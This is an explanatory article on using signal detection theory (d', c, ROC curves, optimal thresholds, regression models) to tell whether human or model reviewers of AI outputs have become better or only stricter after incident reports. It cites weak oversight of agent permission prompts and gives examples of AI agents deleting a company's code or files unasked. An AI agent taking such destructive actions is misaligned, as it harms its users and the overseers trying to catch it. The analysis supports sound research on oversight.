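# Signal-detection methods for separating reviewer bias from sensitivity in AI safety review

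## What AI safety reviewers decide and why flag rates are ambiguous

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty. Psychologists developed it to describe how people decide whether a physical signal, such as a faint tone, is present (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026, *On Bias in Detecting Bias*). Researchers have since applied it to many other kinds of detection. Its main use is to separate two things that affect how often someone answers "yes": how well they can distinguish cases with the signal from cases without it, and how much evidence they want before saying yes.

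In AI safety review, a reviewer looks at something an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and either passes it or flags it as unsafe or wrong so that someone can stop it or examine it further. A flag is the "yes" response in signal-detection terms. Flags are easy to count, but when the count changes, the count alone does not show why. This becomes a practical problem after an incident, when reviewers have just read about a failure and their organisation wants to know whether they have become better at the job or only more nervous.

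### The review task

The most familiar review task is rating a chatbot's answers for harm. For example, when a user asks about mixing household chemicals, a reviewer uses written guidelines to decide whether the answer gives dangerous help.

A newer version involves AI agents, models that take actions as well as produce text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people who have clicked through enough prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic mode the default on most of its plans, partly because users were approving 97% of the permission prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

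In other jobs the reviewer checks a recommendation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that analyses head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist then accepts or overrides the output. Teachers do much the same when they check AI-assigned grades, and *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* uses grading to study when experts accept, revise or override an AI system's recommendations. In these jobs a flag means "this is wrong" more often than "this is dangerous", but the decision has the same structure. The experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may struggle to notice when a diagnostic system has malfunctioned, and requiring them to make their own assessment did not help.

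Whatever the setting, each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Case is truly unsafe** | Hit | Miss |
| **Case is truly safe** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Psychologists call the last of these a "correct rejection" because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. In the radiology example, a miss leaves a bleed untreated, while a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary procedure. For a programmer supervising an agent, a miss might let the agent destroy files, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

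Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases that the reviewer flags. Calculating either rate requires knowing which cases were unsafe. An ordinary decision log records only how many cases the reviewer flagged and how many the reviewer passed. These are the table's column totals, and they don't show which row each case belongs in.

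### Incident reports

An incident report is a written account of an earlier failure or near-failure of an AI system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses that could have, but they note that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025. One of their examples is an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

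Companies, users and victims can write incident reports. Some reports go to a regulator or the developer, and others go to public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which filters and publishes submissions from anyone. A reviewer might come across a report in training material, in a notice from an employer after something has gone wrong, or in the news. Reports are often meant to promote what Wei and Heim call safety learning, in which people adapt in light of past failures. They contrast this with accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible for the harm, and observe that few reporting systems serve both aims.

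Incident reports probably show reviewers a one-sided sample of cases. They describe unsafe cases that got through, while people rarely write up harmless commands that a cautious reviewer stopped unnecessarily. Reviewers who read many of these reports might well start to flag more, but this is conjecture. No published experiment appears to have given incident reports to people who review AI outputs and then measured both their hit rate and their false-alarm rate, so most of the relevant evidence comes from similar tasks.

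### Why a rise in flags has more than one explanation

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 commands a month that an AI agent proposes to run, and 100 of them are unsafe. In January the reviewer flags 150 commands: 60 of the unsafe ones and 90 of the safe ones. At the end of the month the reviewer reads an incident report about an agent that erased a company's code. In February the reviewer flags 180 commands.

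One possibility is that the reviewer learned something. Perhaps the report explained that a certain innocuous-looking command wipes a whole directory without asking for confirmation, and the reviewer now recognises it. In that case the reviewer might catch 90 of the 100 unsafe commands while stopping no more safe ones than before. Discrimination, the ability to tell unsafe cases from safe ones, has improved. (Psychologists call this "sensitivity", a word that means something else in medicine, where it refers to the hit rate.)

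The report may also have contained no usable lesson and only left the reviewer uneasy. In that case, anything that mentions deletion now looks suspect, so the reviewer flags on weaker evidence, catching 65 unsafe commands instead of 60 but also stopping 115 safe ones instead of 90. The reviewer's threshold, the amount of evidence of a problem they require before flagging, has fallen. A reviewer with a low threshold is strict, and one with a high threshold is lenient. Drift is a change in the threshold over time that no rule or instruction calls for.

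Alternatively, the reviewer may not have changed. If the agent moved to riskier work in February and 160 of its 1,000 commands were unsafe, a reviewer with the same habits as in January would flag 96 unsafe commands and 84 safe ones. In this case, the base rate, or the share of cases that are truly unsafe, has gone up.

| | Unsafe cases in the batch | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Total flags | Correct decisions |
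|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 870 |
| February, better detection | 100 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 900 |
| February, greater suspicion | 100 | 65 | 115 | 180 | 850 |
| February, worse batch | 160 | 96 | 84 | 180 | 852 |

These figures are invented, but the organisation would need to respond differently to each of the three versions of February. If detection improved, it should circulate the report more widely. If suspicion grew, the five extra catches came with 25 extra interruptions, a trade-off that may or may not be worthwhile. If the batch got worse, the problem lies with the agent, and the organisation can conclude nothing about the reviewer.

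More than one explanation can apply at once, and the mix of cases is more likely than usual to change after an incident. A developer may patch the model, which makes later cases safer, or start sending more of the risky cases to human reviewers, which raises the share of unsafe cases they see. Still, arithmetic can sometimes rule out an explanation. If only ten cases in 1,000 are unsafe, catching all of them can add at most ten flags, so an increase of a hundred must come mostly from reviewers becoming more suspicious or from a different mix of cases.

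A falling flag rate is ambiguous in the same way. According to the technology blog Hyrax, people in a test of Claude Code's permission prompts stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. Because the commands were known to be dangerous, these are true hit rates, which a log of approvals can't provide. Testers may have tired and stopped reading, which would have reduced their discrimination. They may also have come to expect harmless prompts after approving fifty of them, and raised their threshold for blocking. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what share of safe commands the same people blocked early and late in a session.

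Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of individual prompts, and infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but the same gap could appear if plans were wrong or unwanted far more often than single commands.

### Why accuracy and agreement do not settle it

Having experts establish the right answers and counting how often the reviewer was correct is of limited help. In the table above, the suspicious reviewer makes 850 correct decisions and the unchanged reviewer with a worse batch makes 852, so accuracy barely distinguishes them. When most cases are safe, a reviewer can also score well just by passing them. A reviewer who passed every command in the original batch without reading any of them would be right 900 times, as often as the reviewer who really did improve.

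*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy scores did not reveal a change of this kind. In it, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI assistant that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation said "yes" on weaker evidence than people working alone. Those who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, had a threshold similar to that of the unaided group. This is good evidence that a threshold can move while accuracy stays about the same. However, the task was a word puzzle in which "yes" meant accepting a theme, so the result is poor evidence about how safety reviewers behave.

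The problem is no smaller when the reviewer is a language model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check the work of other language models and argued that a judge that rejects more work may only be more suspicious.

Agreement between reviewers is also ambiguous. Two people who each approved 97% of prompts at random would agree about 94% of the time. Some statistics correct for chance agreement, but they do not show where the reviewers' thresholds lie. If a whole team becomes stricter after reading the same incident report, its members can still agree as often as before. Two reviewers who are equally good at telling safe from unsafe will regularly disagree if one needs more evidence than the other to flag a prompt.

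The right threshold depends on the cases and on how much harm each kind of error does, so neither a strict nor a lenient threshold is inherently better. Similarly, in the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept an AI system's advice improves results when the system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

### Oversight as error detection

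These distinctions now matter in law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has cautioned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection to analyze oversight, which they consider effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. These risks arise because the system's outputs may be inaccurate or unfair, and they call both kinds of problem "errors". Overseers must reliably detect errors to reliably reduce these risks. The paper divides detection into the two parts already described: how well people can detect errors, and how inclined they are to report one given the evidence they perceive.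 Features of the task, the system and the person can affect either part.

An overseer can therefore fail to report errors for two reasons, which need different remedies. One who cannot see the errors needs better information or training, while one who sees the signs but wants to be nearly certain before speaking up may need different instructions or a manager who does not punish false alarms.

Gaube and colleagues, a larger group that includes Langer and Baum, adopt this view of monitoring and add that overseers need access to the relevant cues, have to notice them, and have to interpret them correctly. Interpretation depends partly on prior beliefs and on how bad the overseer thinks errors and interventions would be. An incident report could plausibly affect several of these steps at once. It could point out a cue the reader had never noticed, which would tend to improve discrimination,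 and it could make a miss seem more likely or more serious, which would tend to lower the threshold.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker also make clear that an overseer who spots an error must have the authority and the practical means to intervene. Otherwise, oversight can create an illusion of control. Their argument is therefore best read as claiming that detection is necessary but not sufficient for effective oversight.

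Signal-detection analysis is harder to apply to unfair outputs. If an AI tool says a scan shows bleeding, that is either true or false, even if it takes a while to establish which. If a hiring tool gives an applicant a low score, whether this is unfair depends on the standard. One standard might require that equally qualified applicants get equal scores, and another that the tool select men and women at equal rates. A flag on the same applicant could be a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second. Langer, Baum and Schlicker respond that the analysis still applies, but that someone has to choose a standard of fairness first. That choice cannot be neutral, because the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Unequal treatment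 of groups may also show up only across many decisions, in which case a reviewer who sees one applicant at a time could not detect it.

Jakob and colleagues provide an example of choosing a standard. Their participants reviewed pay-raise decisions made by a panel of human supervisors. The researchers first taught participants a rule for determining who deserved a raise from three performance scores. They then told participants about complaints of bias and asked them to flag suspicious decisions. A decision counted as possible discrimination if it departed from the rule in either direction, so every flag could be scored as right or wrong.

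Even so, participants' standard of fairness did not stay entirely fixed. They flagged harmful decisions more readily, mainly because they used a lower threshold, with only a small effect on discrimination. A further study in the series traced the difference to how participants determined what a fair decision would have been. Their apparent willingness to flag on less evidence was therefore partly a different idea of what counts as unfair. Reviewers who judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful have no rule as clear as one based on three scores, and an incident report could change their idea of harm in the same way.

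## The signal-detection model and its two measures

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar. After the Second World War, radar and sonar operators had to pick weak signals out of background clutter, and the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people do this, according to Acoustics Today (2015). Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, worked out how an observer who receives a varying voltage should decide whether it is noise alone or noise plus a signal. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, treated a person looking for a light against an evenly lit background in a similar way. Part of the idea dates back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, proposed that how heavy an object feels varies randomly from one lift to the next. The lighter of two weights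 will therefore sometimes feel heavier, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, and a person who picks the wrong one is reporting a real sensation rather than guessing.

### Evidence, two distributions and a threshold

The model applies to AI review with little change. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command, and the reviewer notices that it deletes files and touches a folder outside the project, and that the agent's explanation is vague. The model represents these observations together as a single number, the strength of the evidence that the command is unsafe. Nobody writes this number down, and the reviewer may experience it only as a degree of unease.

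Unsafe commands produce higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary a lot, because a routine clean-up of temporary files can look alarming and a destructive command can look ordinary. The same command may also seem more or less worrying depending on how closely a reviewer reads it. A graph of the evidence from many safe commands would show a hump, and a graph for unsafe commands would show another hump further to the right, partly overlapping the first. In the standard version of the model, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation (spread), although real data often depart from this.

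The reviewer flags a command when the evidence exceeds a threshold on this scale. The hit rate is the share of the unsafe hump to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the safe hump to the right of it. A reviewer who becomes stricter moves the threshold to the left, which raises both rates, while becoming more lenient lowers both.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that a reviewer can catch more unsafe commands while stopping fewer safe ones only if the humps overlap less. The overlap shrinks if the humps move further apart or if each becomes narrower. An incident report that teaches reviewers to recognise a dangerous command might move the humps apart. A rule that reviewers must read every command twice might narrow the humps by making reviewers' impressions less erratic.

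Psychologists usually call a low threshold "liberal" and a high one "conservative". A conservative reviewer in this sense stops few things, which is confusing in safety work, where the word suggests someone who stops many.

### Calculating d' and c

An organisation can get cases with known answers by placing seeded cases, unannounced, among the reviewer's ordinary work. Suppose it seeds 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands, and the reviewer flags 70 of the unsafe ones and 20 of the safe ones. Then the hit rate H is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.20.

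A function called z then converts these proportions into distances. For any proportion P, z(P) is the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half of the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV.

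The reviewer flagged 20% of the safe commands, so 80% of the safe hump lies to the left of the threshold. The threshold must therefore be z(0.80), or 0.842, standard deviations above the average safe command. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, this is the same as −z(F). The reviewer also flagged 70% of the unsafe commands, which puts the threshold z(0.70), or 0.524, standard deviations below the average unsafe command. The threshold lies between the two averages, so adding these distances gives the full distance from one average to the other. This is d', the measure of discrimination:

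d' = z(H) − z(F) = 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37

The measure of the threshold, c, is its distance from the point halfway between the two averages. The halfway point is d'/2, or 0.683, above the average safe command, and the threshold is 0.842 above it, so c is 0.842 − 0.683, or 0.16. In general, c is −z(F) − ½[z(H) − z(F)], which simplifies to:

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)] = −0.5(0.524 − 0.842) = 0.16

When c is 0, the reviewer misses unsafe cases at the same rate as they wrongly flag safe ones. A positive c means the reviewer is lenient and a negative c means they are strict, so this reviewer is slightly lenient.

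A d' of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell safe from unsafe, and d' has no upper limit. Negative values usually come from chance or from people mixing up the responses, but they can also have other causes. WISE's tutorial *Signal Detection* describes a construction worker who claims to be totally deaf and takes a hearing test. He says "yes" on half of the silent trials but on only 10% of those with a sound, which gives a d' of −1.28. Someone who heard nothing would say "yes" about equally often in both cases, so he is probably pretending.

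Published values of c need care because sources define it differently. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures it from the average of the noise distribution (here, the safe cases), as does WISE. Others, including the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, measure it from the halfway point but leave out the minus sign. Depending on the source, the same reviewer could have a c of 0.84, 0.16 or −0.16.

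### Two reviewers with the same hit rate

Now suppose that the reviewer reads an incident report, and the organisation seeds another 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands. This time the reviewer catches 85 of the unsafe ones. That looks like an improvement, but it is consistent with very different results on the safe commands:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
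| Afterwards, if only stricter | 0.85 | 0.38 | 1.34 | −0.37 |
| Afterwards, if better at detection | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.88 | −0.10 |

If the reviewer now flags 38 of the safe commands, the threshold has become stricter by about half a standard deviation. Discrimination is essentially unchanged, since the difference between 1.37 and 1.34 is far too small to be meaningful with this many cases. If the reviewer still flags only 20 safe commands, discrimination has improved a good deal. An organisation that seeded only unsafe commands would see 85 catches in both cases and could not tell them apart.

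The value of c also falls when detection improves, from 0.16 to −0.10, even though the reviewer flags exactly as many safe commands as before. This is because c is measured from the halfway point between the two humps, which moved right when the unsafe hump did, while the threshold stayed 0.842 standard deviations above the average safe command. If c had stayed at 0.16 while d' rose to 1.88, the hit rate would be 0.78 and the false-alarm rate 0.14, so the improvement would appear partly as more catches and partly as fewer interruptions. For this reviewer, it appears entirely as more catches. The change is mostly in discrimination, but whether the threshold also moved depends on whether it is measured from the average safe command or from the halfway point.

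Neither d' nor c depends on how many of the cases are unsafe, because H is calculated only from unsafe cases and F only from safe ones. In the earlier example, the reviewer had a worse batch in February but flagged 60% of the unsafe commands and 10% of the safe ones in both months. The number of flags rose from 150 to 180, but d' and c would have stayed the same.

Percent correct lacks this advantage and can also rank people wrongly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two imaginary people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but both have a d' of 2.0. If the model is right, their memories are equally good, and the second person is much more willing to say "old".

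Quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in threshold, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults.

### The ROC curve

A reviewer with a given d' can have many different pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, depending on the threshold. A graph of all these pairs, with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, is a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves a reviewer along the curve, and changing discrimination moves them to a different curve. These are some points on the curves for the two levels of discrimination in the example:

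| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d' = 1.37 | Hit rate if d' = 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The reviewer who only became stricter moved down the middle column, from 0.70 to about 0.86. The one who improved at detection moved across the 0.20 row.

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which people in the field found disturbing and mysterious. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because radiologists used different thresholds for flagging an image. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images and flag readily, then re-examine the flagged ones with a threshold that required more evidence.

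The area under the ROC curve summarises discrimination in a single number. It is 0.5 for a reviewer who can't tell safe cases from unsafe ones and 1 for a reviewer who always can. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gives the reviewer stronger evidence of a problem than a randomly chosen safe one.

To see why, suppose the threshold sits exactly at one unsafe case's level of evidence. The share of safe cases below it is one minus the false-alarm rate, which on the graph is the length of a horizontal strip from the curve to the right-hand edge. The strips for all the unsafe cases together fill the area under the curve, so their average length equals that area.

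Under the equal-variance model, the area follows from d'. The difference between the evidence from a random unsafe case and a random safe one has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The area is the probability that this difference is positive, which equals the share of a standard normal curve to the left of d'/√2. It is 0.83 for both the reviewer before the incident report and the stricter version afterwards, and 0.91 for the version with better detection.

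### Confidence ratings

A single pair of rates gives only one point on the curve, and the rest comes from the model. To trace more of it, an experimenter could ask reviewers to be strict in one session and lenient in another, or could change the base rate or the rewards. A cheaper method is to ask how confident they are in each decision. Suppose the reviewer, before reading the incident report, had rated the same 200 seeded commands on a five-point scale:

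| Rating | Unsafe commands | Safe commands |
|---|---|---|
| 5, surely unsafe | 39 | 5 |
| 4, probably unsafe | 31 | 15 |
| 3, unsure | 16 | 18 |
| 2, probably safe | 9 | 22 |
| 1, surely safe | 5 | 40 |

The analyst then calculates the rates as if the reviewer had used several thresholds. If only a 5 counts as a flag, the hit rate is 0.39 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05. Counting 4s as well gives 0.70 and 0.20, the reviewer's actual rates. Adding the 3s gives 0.86 and 0.38, and adding the 2s gives 0.95 and 0.60. Five ratings give four points, because counting every rating as a flag would put both rates at 1.

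A reviewer who used to stop only commands rated 4 or 5 might become stricter by also stopping the ones they feel unsure about. By these figures, that change would give them almost the same rates as the stricter reviewer after the incident report, even though they have learned nothing new about any of the commands.

Ratings also let us check the model. If the two distributions are normal and have the same spread, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The invented ratings are consistent with this, since all four points give a d' between 1.37 and 1.39. A yes-or-no test can't reveal a violation, because it gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and some combination of d' and c will fit any such pair exactly.

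The simplest way to get the area from ratings is to join the points with straight lines. For this reviewer it gives 0.82, slightly below the 0.83 from the smooth curve. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate discrimination. They prefer a smooth curve, which assumes normal distributions but not equal spreads.

### Rates of zero and one

A careful reviewer who sees only a few seeded cases may well flag none of the safe ones. The false-alarm rate is then 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the formulas for d' and c give no finite value. The same problem occurs when a reviewer catches every unsafe case. Neither result shows that the reviewer is perfect, since the reviewer would probably make an error on a longer test.

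The log-linear correction deals with this by adding half a case to each of the four outcomes. The corrected hit rate is the number of hits plus 0.5, divided by the number of unsafe cases plus 1. The false-alarm rate is corrected the same way, using false alarms and safe cases. If a reviewer flags 14 of 20 unsafe commands and none of 20 safe ones, the corrected rates are 14.5/21, or 0.69, and 0.5/21, or 0.024. These give a d' of 2.48 and a c of 0.74. Advocates of the method recommend applying it to every reviewer, including those without extreme rates. For the reviewer in the main example, it reduces d' only slightly, from 1.37 to 1.35.

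A common alternative changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) compared the two methods using simulated observers whose true d' was known, with 10,000 experiments for each combination of conditions. The log-linear method was usually less biased, and its errors were always underestimates of d'. The alternative sometimes overestimated d' and sometimes underestimated it.

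In simulations, both methods gave biased estimates of d', and the bias grew as the observer's threshold became more extreme. With 100 trials, a true d' of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, the alternative method gave an average d' of 0.56. In a study of incident reports, a reviewer who becomes very strict could therefore seem worse at telling reports apart even if that ability has not changed.

The corrected value also depends heavily on the length of the test. A reviewer who flags 70 of 100 unsafe commands and none of 100 safe ones gets a d' of 3.10, against 2.48 for the reviewer with the same uncorrected rates on 20 of each. Part of that difference comes from the correction itself, so comparing the two reviewers would be unwise. Using more cases, or cases that are harder to judge, is a better solution where possible. Confidence ratings also help, because the points on the curve are rarely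 all extreme.

### The best threshold

The model describes where a reviewer's threshold is, and it can also be used to work out where the threshold should be, given how common unsafe cases are and how much harm each kind of error does.

Let p be the base rate. Before the reviewer looks at a case, the odds that it is unsafe are p/(1 − p). If 5% of commands are unsafe, the odds are 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an unsafe case is than a safe one to produce evidence of that strength.

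Flagging makes sense when the expected cost of passing the case is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. This is true when the probability that the case is unsafe, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is safe, times the cost of a false alarm. (The cost of a miss here means how much worse it is than a hit, and the cost of a false alarm means how much worse it is than a correct pass.) Rearranging, the reviewer should flag when:

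likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

It remains to turn the likelihood ratio into a position on the evidence scale. At a distance x from the halfway point, the height of the unsafe bell curve is proportional to exp[−(x − d'/2)²/2], and the height of the safe one to exp[−(x + d'/2)²/2]. When one is divided by the other, the squared terms cancel, leaving a likelihood ratio of exp(d'x). Taking logarithms gives the best threshold, c*:

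c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

With p = 0.05, equal costs and a d' of 1.37, c* is ln(19)/1.37, or about 2.2. This is an extremely lenient threshold. If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the cost ratio exactly cancels the odds, and c* falls to 0. The table shows what happens to 1,000 commands, 50 of them unsafe, if the reviewer has the best threshold for various costs:

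| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 65 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 272 |
| 100 | −1.2 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 716 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this reviewer does best by flagging about six commands, which produces 49 errors, compared with 50 from flagging nothing. The reviewer's judgement is almost useless here because so few commands are unsafe that most alarms would be false. But treating the two errors as equally bad is unrealistic for an AI agent that can delete files. If an unnecessary interruption takes three minutes and an unsafe command takes an hour to put right, a miss wastes 20 times as much time as a false alarm, and the best threshold is close to the halfway point.

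Landy describes an acute form of this conflict in airport baggage screening. Bombs are very rare, which favours a lenient threshold, but missing one could be catastrophic, which favours a strict one. The formula weighs these against each other, but someone has to decide how bad each error would be. Scurich (2022), writing about aviation security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors an inherently subjective value judgement. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) add that people can't sensibly choose a threshold from their values alone, because the right one also depends on the base rate. An instruction to "err on the side of caution" is incomplete for the same reason, since how many safe commands a reviewer should be willing to stop depends partly on how many unsafe ones there are.

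The best threshold also depends on d'. When unsafe cases are rare and costs are equal, raising d' from 1.37 to 1.88 lowers c* from about 2.2 to 1.6. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, stress that a person who is worse at telling two things apart should often have a more extreme threshold, in whichever direction the base rate and costs favour. In one of their examples, two people face the same risks and costs, but the best c is 0.7 for the person with a d' of 2.0 and 1.2 for the person with a d' of 1.1. If an AI system's unsafe actions become harder to recognise, a sensible reviewer might change their threshold for that reason alone.

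Lynn and Barrett also show that the best threshold need not be the most accurate one. They analysed an experiment in which people earned or lost points each time they judged whether a face was angry. In a group of 67 people who lost especially many points for misses, those with stricter thresholds tended to be less accurate but to earn more points. In another group of 75, who saw few angry faces, those with more lenient thresholds tended to be more accurate and to earn more points. A safety team that rewards reviewers for accuracy could therefore push them away from the threshold that does the least harm.

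### When a shift after an incident report makes sense

The formula can be used to check whether the stricter reviewer was right to become stricter. Suppose that 5% of commands are unsafe. For every 1,000 commands, the reviewer now catches 7.5 more unsafe ones and stops 171 more safe ones, or about 23 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 15 false alarms, the change has made things worse. If 10% of commands are unsafe, the same change adds only about 11 false alarms per extra catch and is an improvement.

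At a base rate of 5%, the reviewer's original threshold was the best one for someone who thinks a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and the new threshold is the best one for someone who thinks it is about 31 times as bad. To justify the whole shift, the incident report would need to give the reviewer good reason to double their estimate of either the odds that a command is unsafe or how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

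Some reports could give a reviewer new information about the base rate or about the harm a miss would do. One might show that the agent the reviewer supervises has started deleting files without being asked. Another might show that such deletions also destroy the backups, so that a miss loses days of work instead of an hour. If the reviewer became stricter after reading either report, the shift would still count as drift, but it would be a sensible response to the new information rather than a mistake, even if no rule required it.

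A vivid account of an accident the reviewer already knew about, or a report about another company's agent with access to different tools, might make the reviewer just as nervous as relevant new evidence would, while giving them little reason to change their estimate of the risk or the cost. The values of d' and c would be the same whether or not the report justified the reviewer's shift in criterion. To judge whether the shift was reasonable, an organisation would also need its own estimates of the base rate and the costs, and to know what the reviewer believed about them before reading the report.

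## Estimating thresholds and discrimination from many reviewers

The formulas for d' and c use one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, so they suit a single reviewer who has judged many seeded cases. An organisation studying how an incident report affected its reviewers is more likely to have dozens of them, each with only a few seeded cases, some judged before the report and some after. The usual solution is to fit a single regression to all the individual decisions and calculate the changes in d' and c from its coefficients.

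### The model as a regression

Probit regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up the effects of several predictors and converting the total into a probability. The conversion uses Φ, the inverse of z, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. The signal-detection model uses the same bell curve, so the regression coefficients are distances on the reviewer's evidence scale.

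Let U be 1 if a case is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and let R be 1 if the reviewer has read the incident report and 0 if not. The model is:

P(flag) = Φ(α + βU + γR + δUR)

For a safe case before the report, every term except α is zero, so α equals z(F). For an unsafe case before the report, the total is α + β, which equals z(H), so β is z(H) − z(F), the d' before the report. After the report, d' is β + δ, so the interaction coefficient δ is the change in discrimination.

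The threshold c is −(α + β/2) before the report and −(α + γ + (β + δ)/2) afterwards, so it changes by −γ − δ/2. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, derives the same conversions for people at speed-dating events who guess whether a partner is interested in them.

In the earlier example, the reviewer went from catching 70 of 100 unsafe commands to catching 85, and either flagged more safe commands (38 instead of 20) or did not. The coefficients for the two versions are:

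| | γ | δ (change in d') | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only stricter | 0.54 | −0.02 | −0.52 |
| Better at detection | 0 | 0.51 | −0.26 |

In the second row, c falls even though γ is 0, because with this coding γ depends on how the threshold moves relative to the average safe case, not the halfway point. If the analyst codes safe cases as −½ and unsafe ones as ½, the intercept is −c and the change in c is −γ. Both codings predict the same probabilities. But an analyst who reports γ as "the change in bias" would find no change with the first coding and a stricter reviewer with the second, so it is important to state which coding was used.

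### Differences between reviewers and between cases

The simplest way to fit this model is to pool everyone's decisions as if they came from one person. This makes reviewers look less able to tell unsafe commands from safe ones than they are. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 unsafe and 100 safe commands. The strict one flags 93 of the unsafe commands and 55 of the safe ones, and the lenient one flags 45 and 7. Each has a d' of 1.35. Together they flag 138 of 200 unsafe commands and 62 of 200 safe ones, which gives a pooled d' of 0.99.

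Pooling reviewers who have the same sensitivity but different thresholds underestimates d'. Two such reviewers are on the same ROC curve, but the average of their hit and false-alarm rates is on the straight line between them, which lies below the curve. If the thresholds of a large group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, pooling divides d' by √(1 + s²).

This could produce a false finding about how incident reports affect reviewers. Suppose a report alarms some reviewers and leaves others unmoved, so that s rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If every reviewer's d' stays at 1.37, the pooled value falls from 1.31 to 1.07. The report would seem to have reduced reviewers' sensitivity, when it had only made their thresholds more varied.

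Cases differ too, since some safe commands look alarming to everyone. In *Signal detection models with random participant and item effects*, Rouder, Lu and colleagues (2007) studied this problem in memory experiments and concluded that combining data across people, items or both underestimates how well people discriminate, however much data researchers collect. The cases seeded after the report may also happen to be easier than those seeded before it. All the reviewers would then seem to improve together, and recruiting more reviewers would not correct the error.

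A multilevel model deals with both kinds of variation by giving each reviewer i and each case j their own adjustments:

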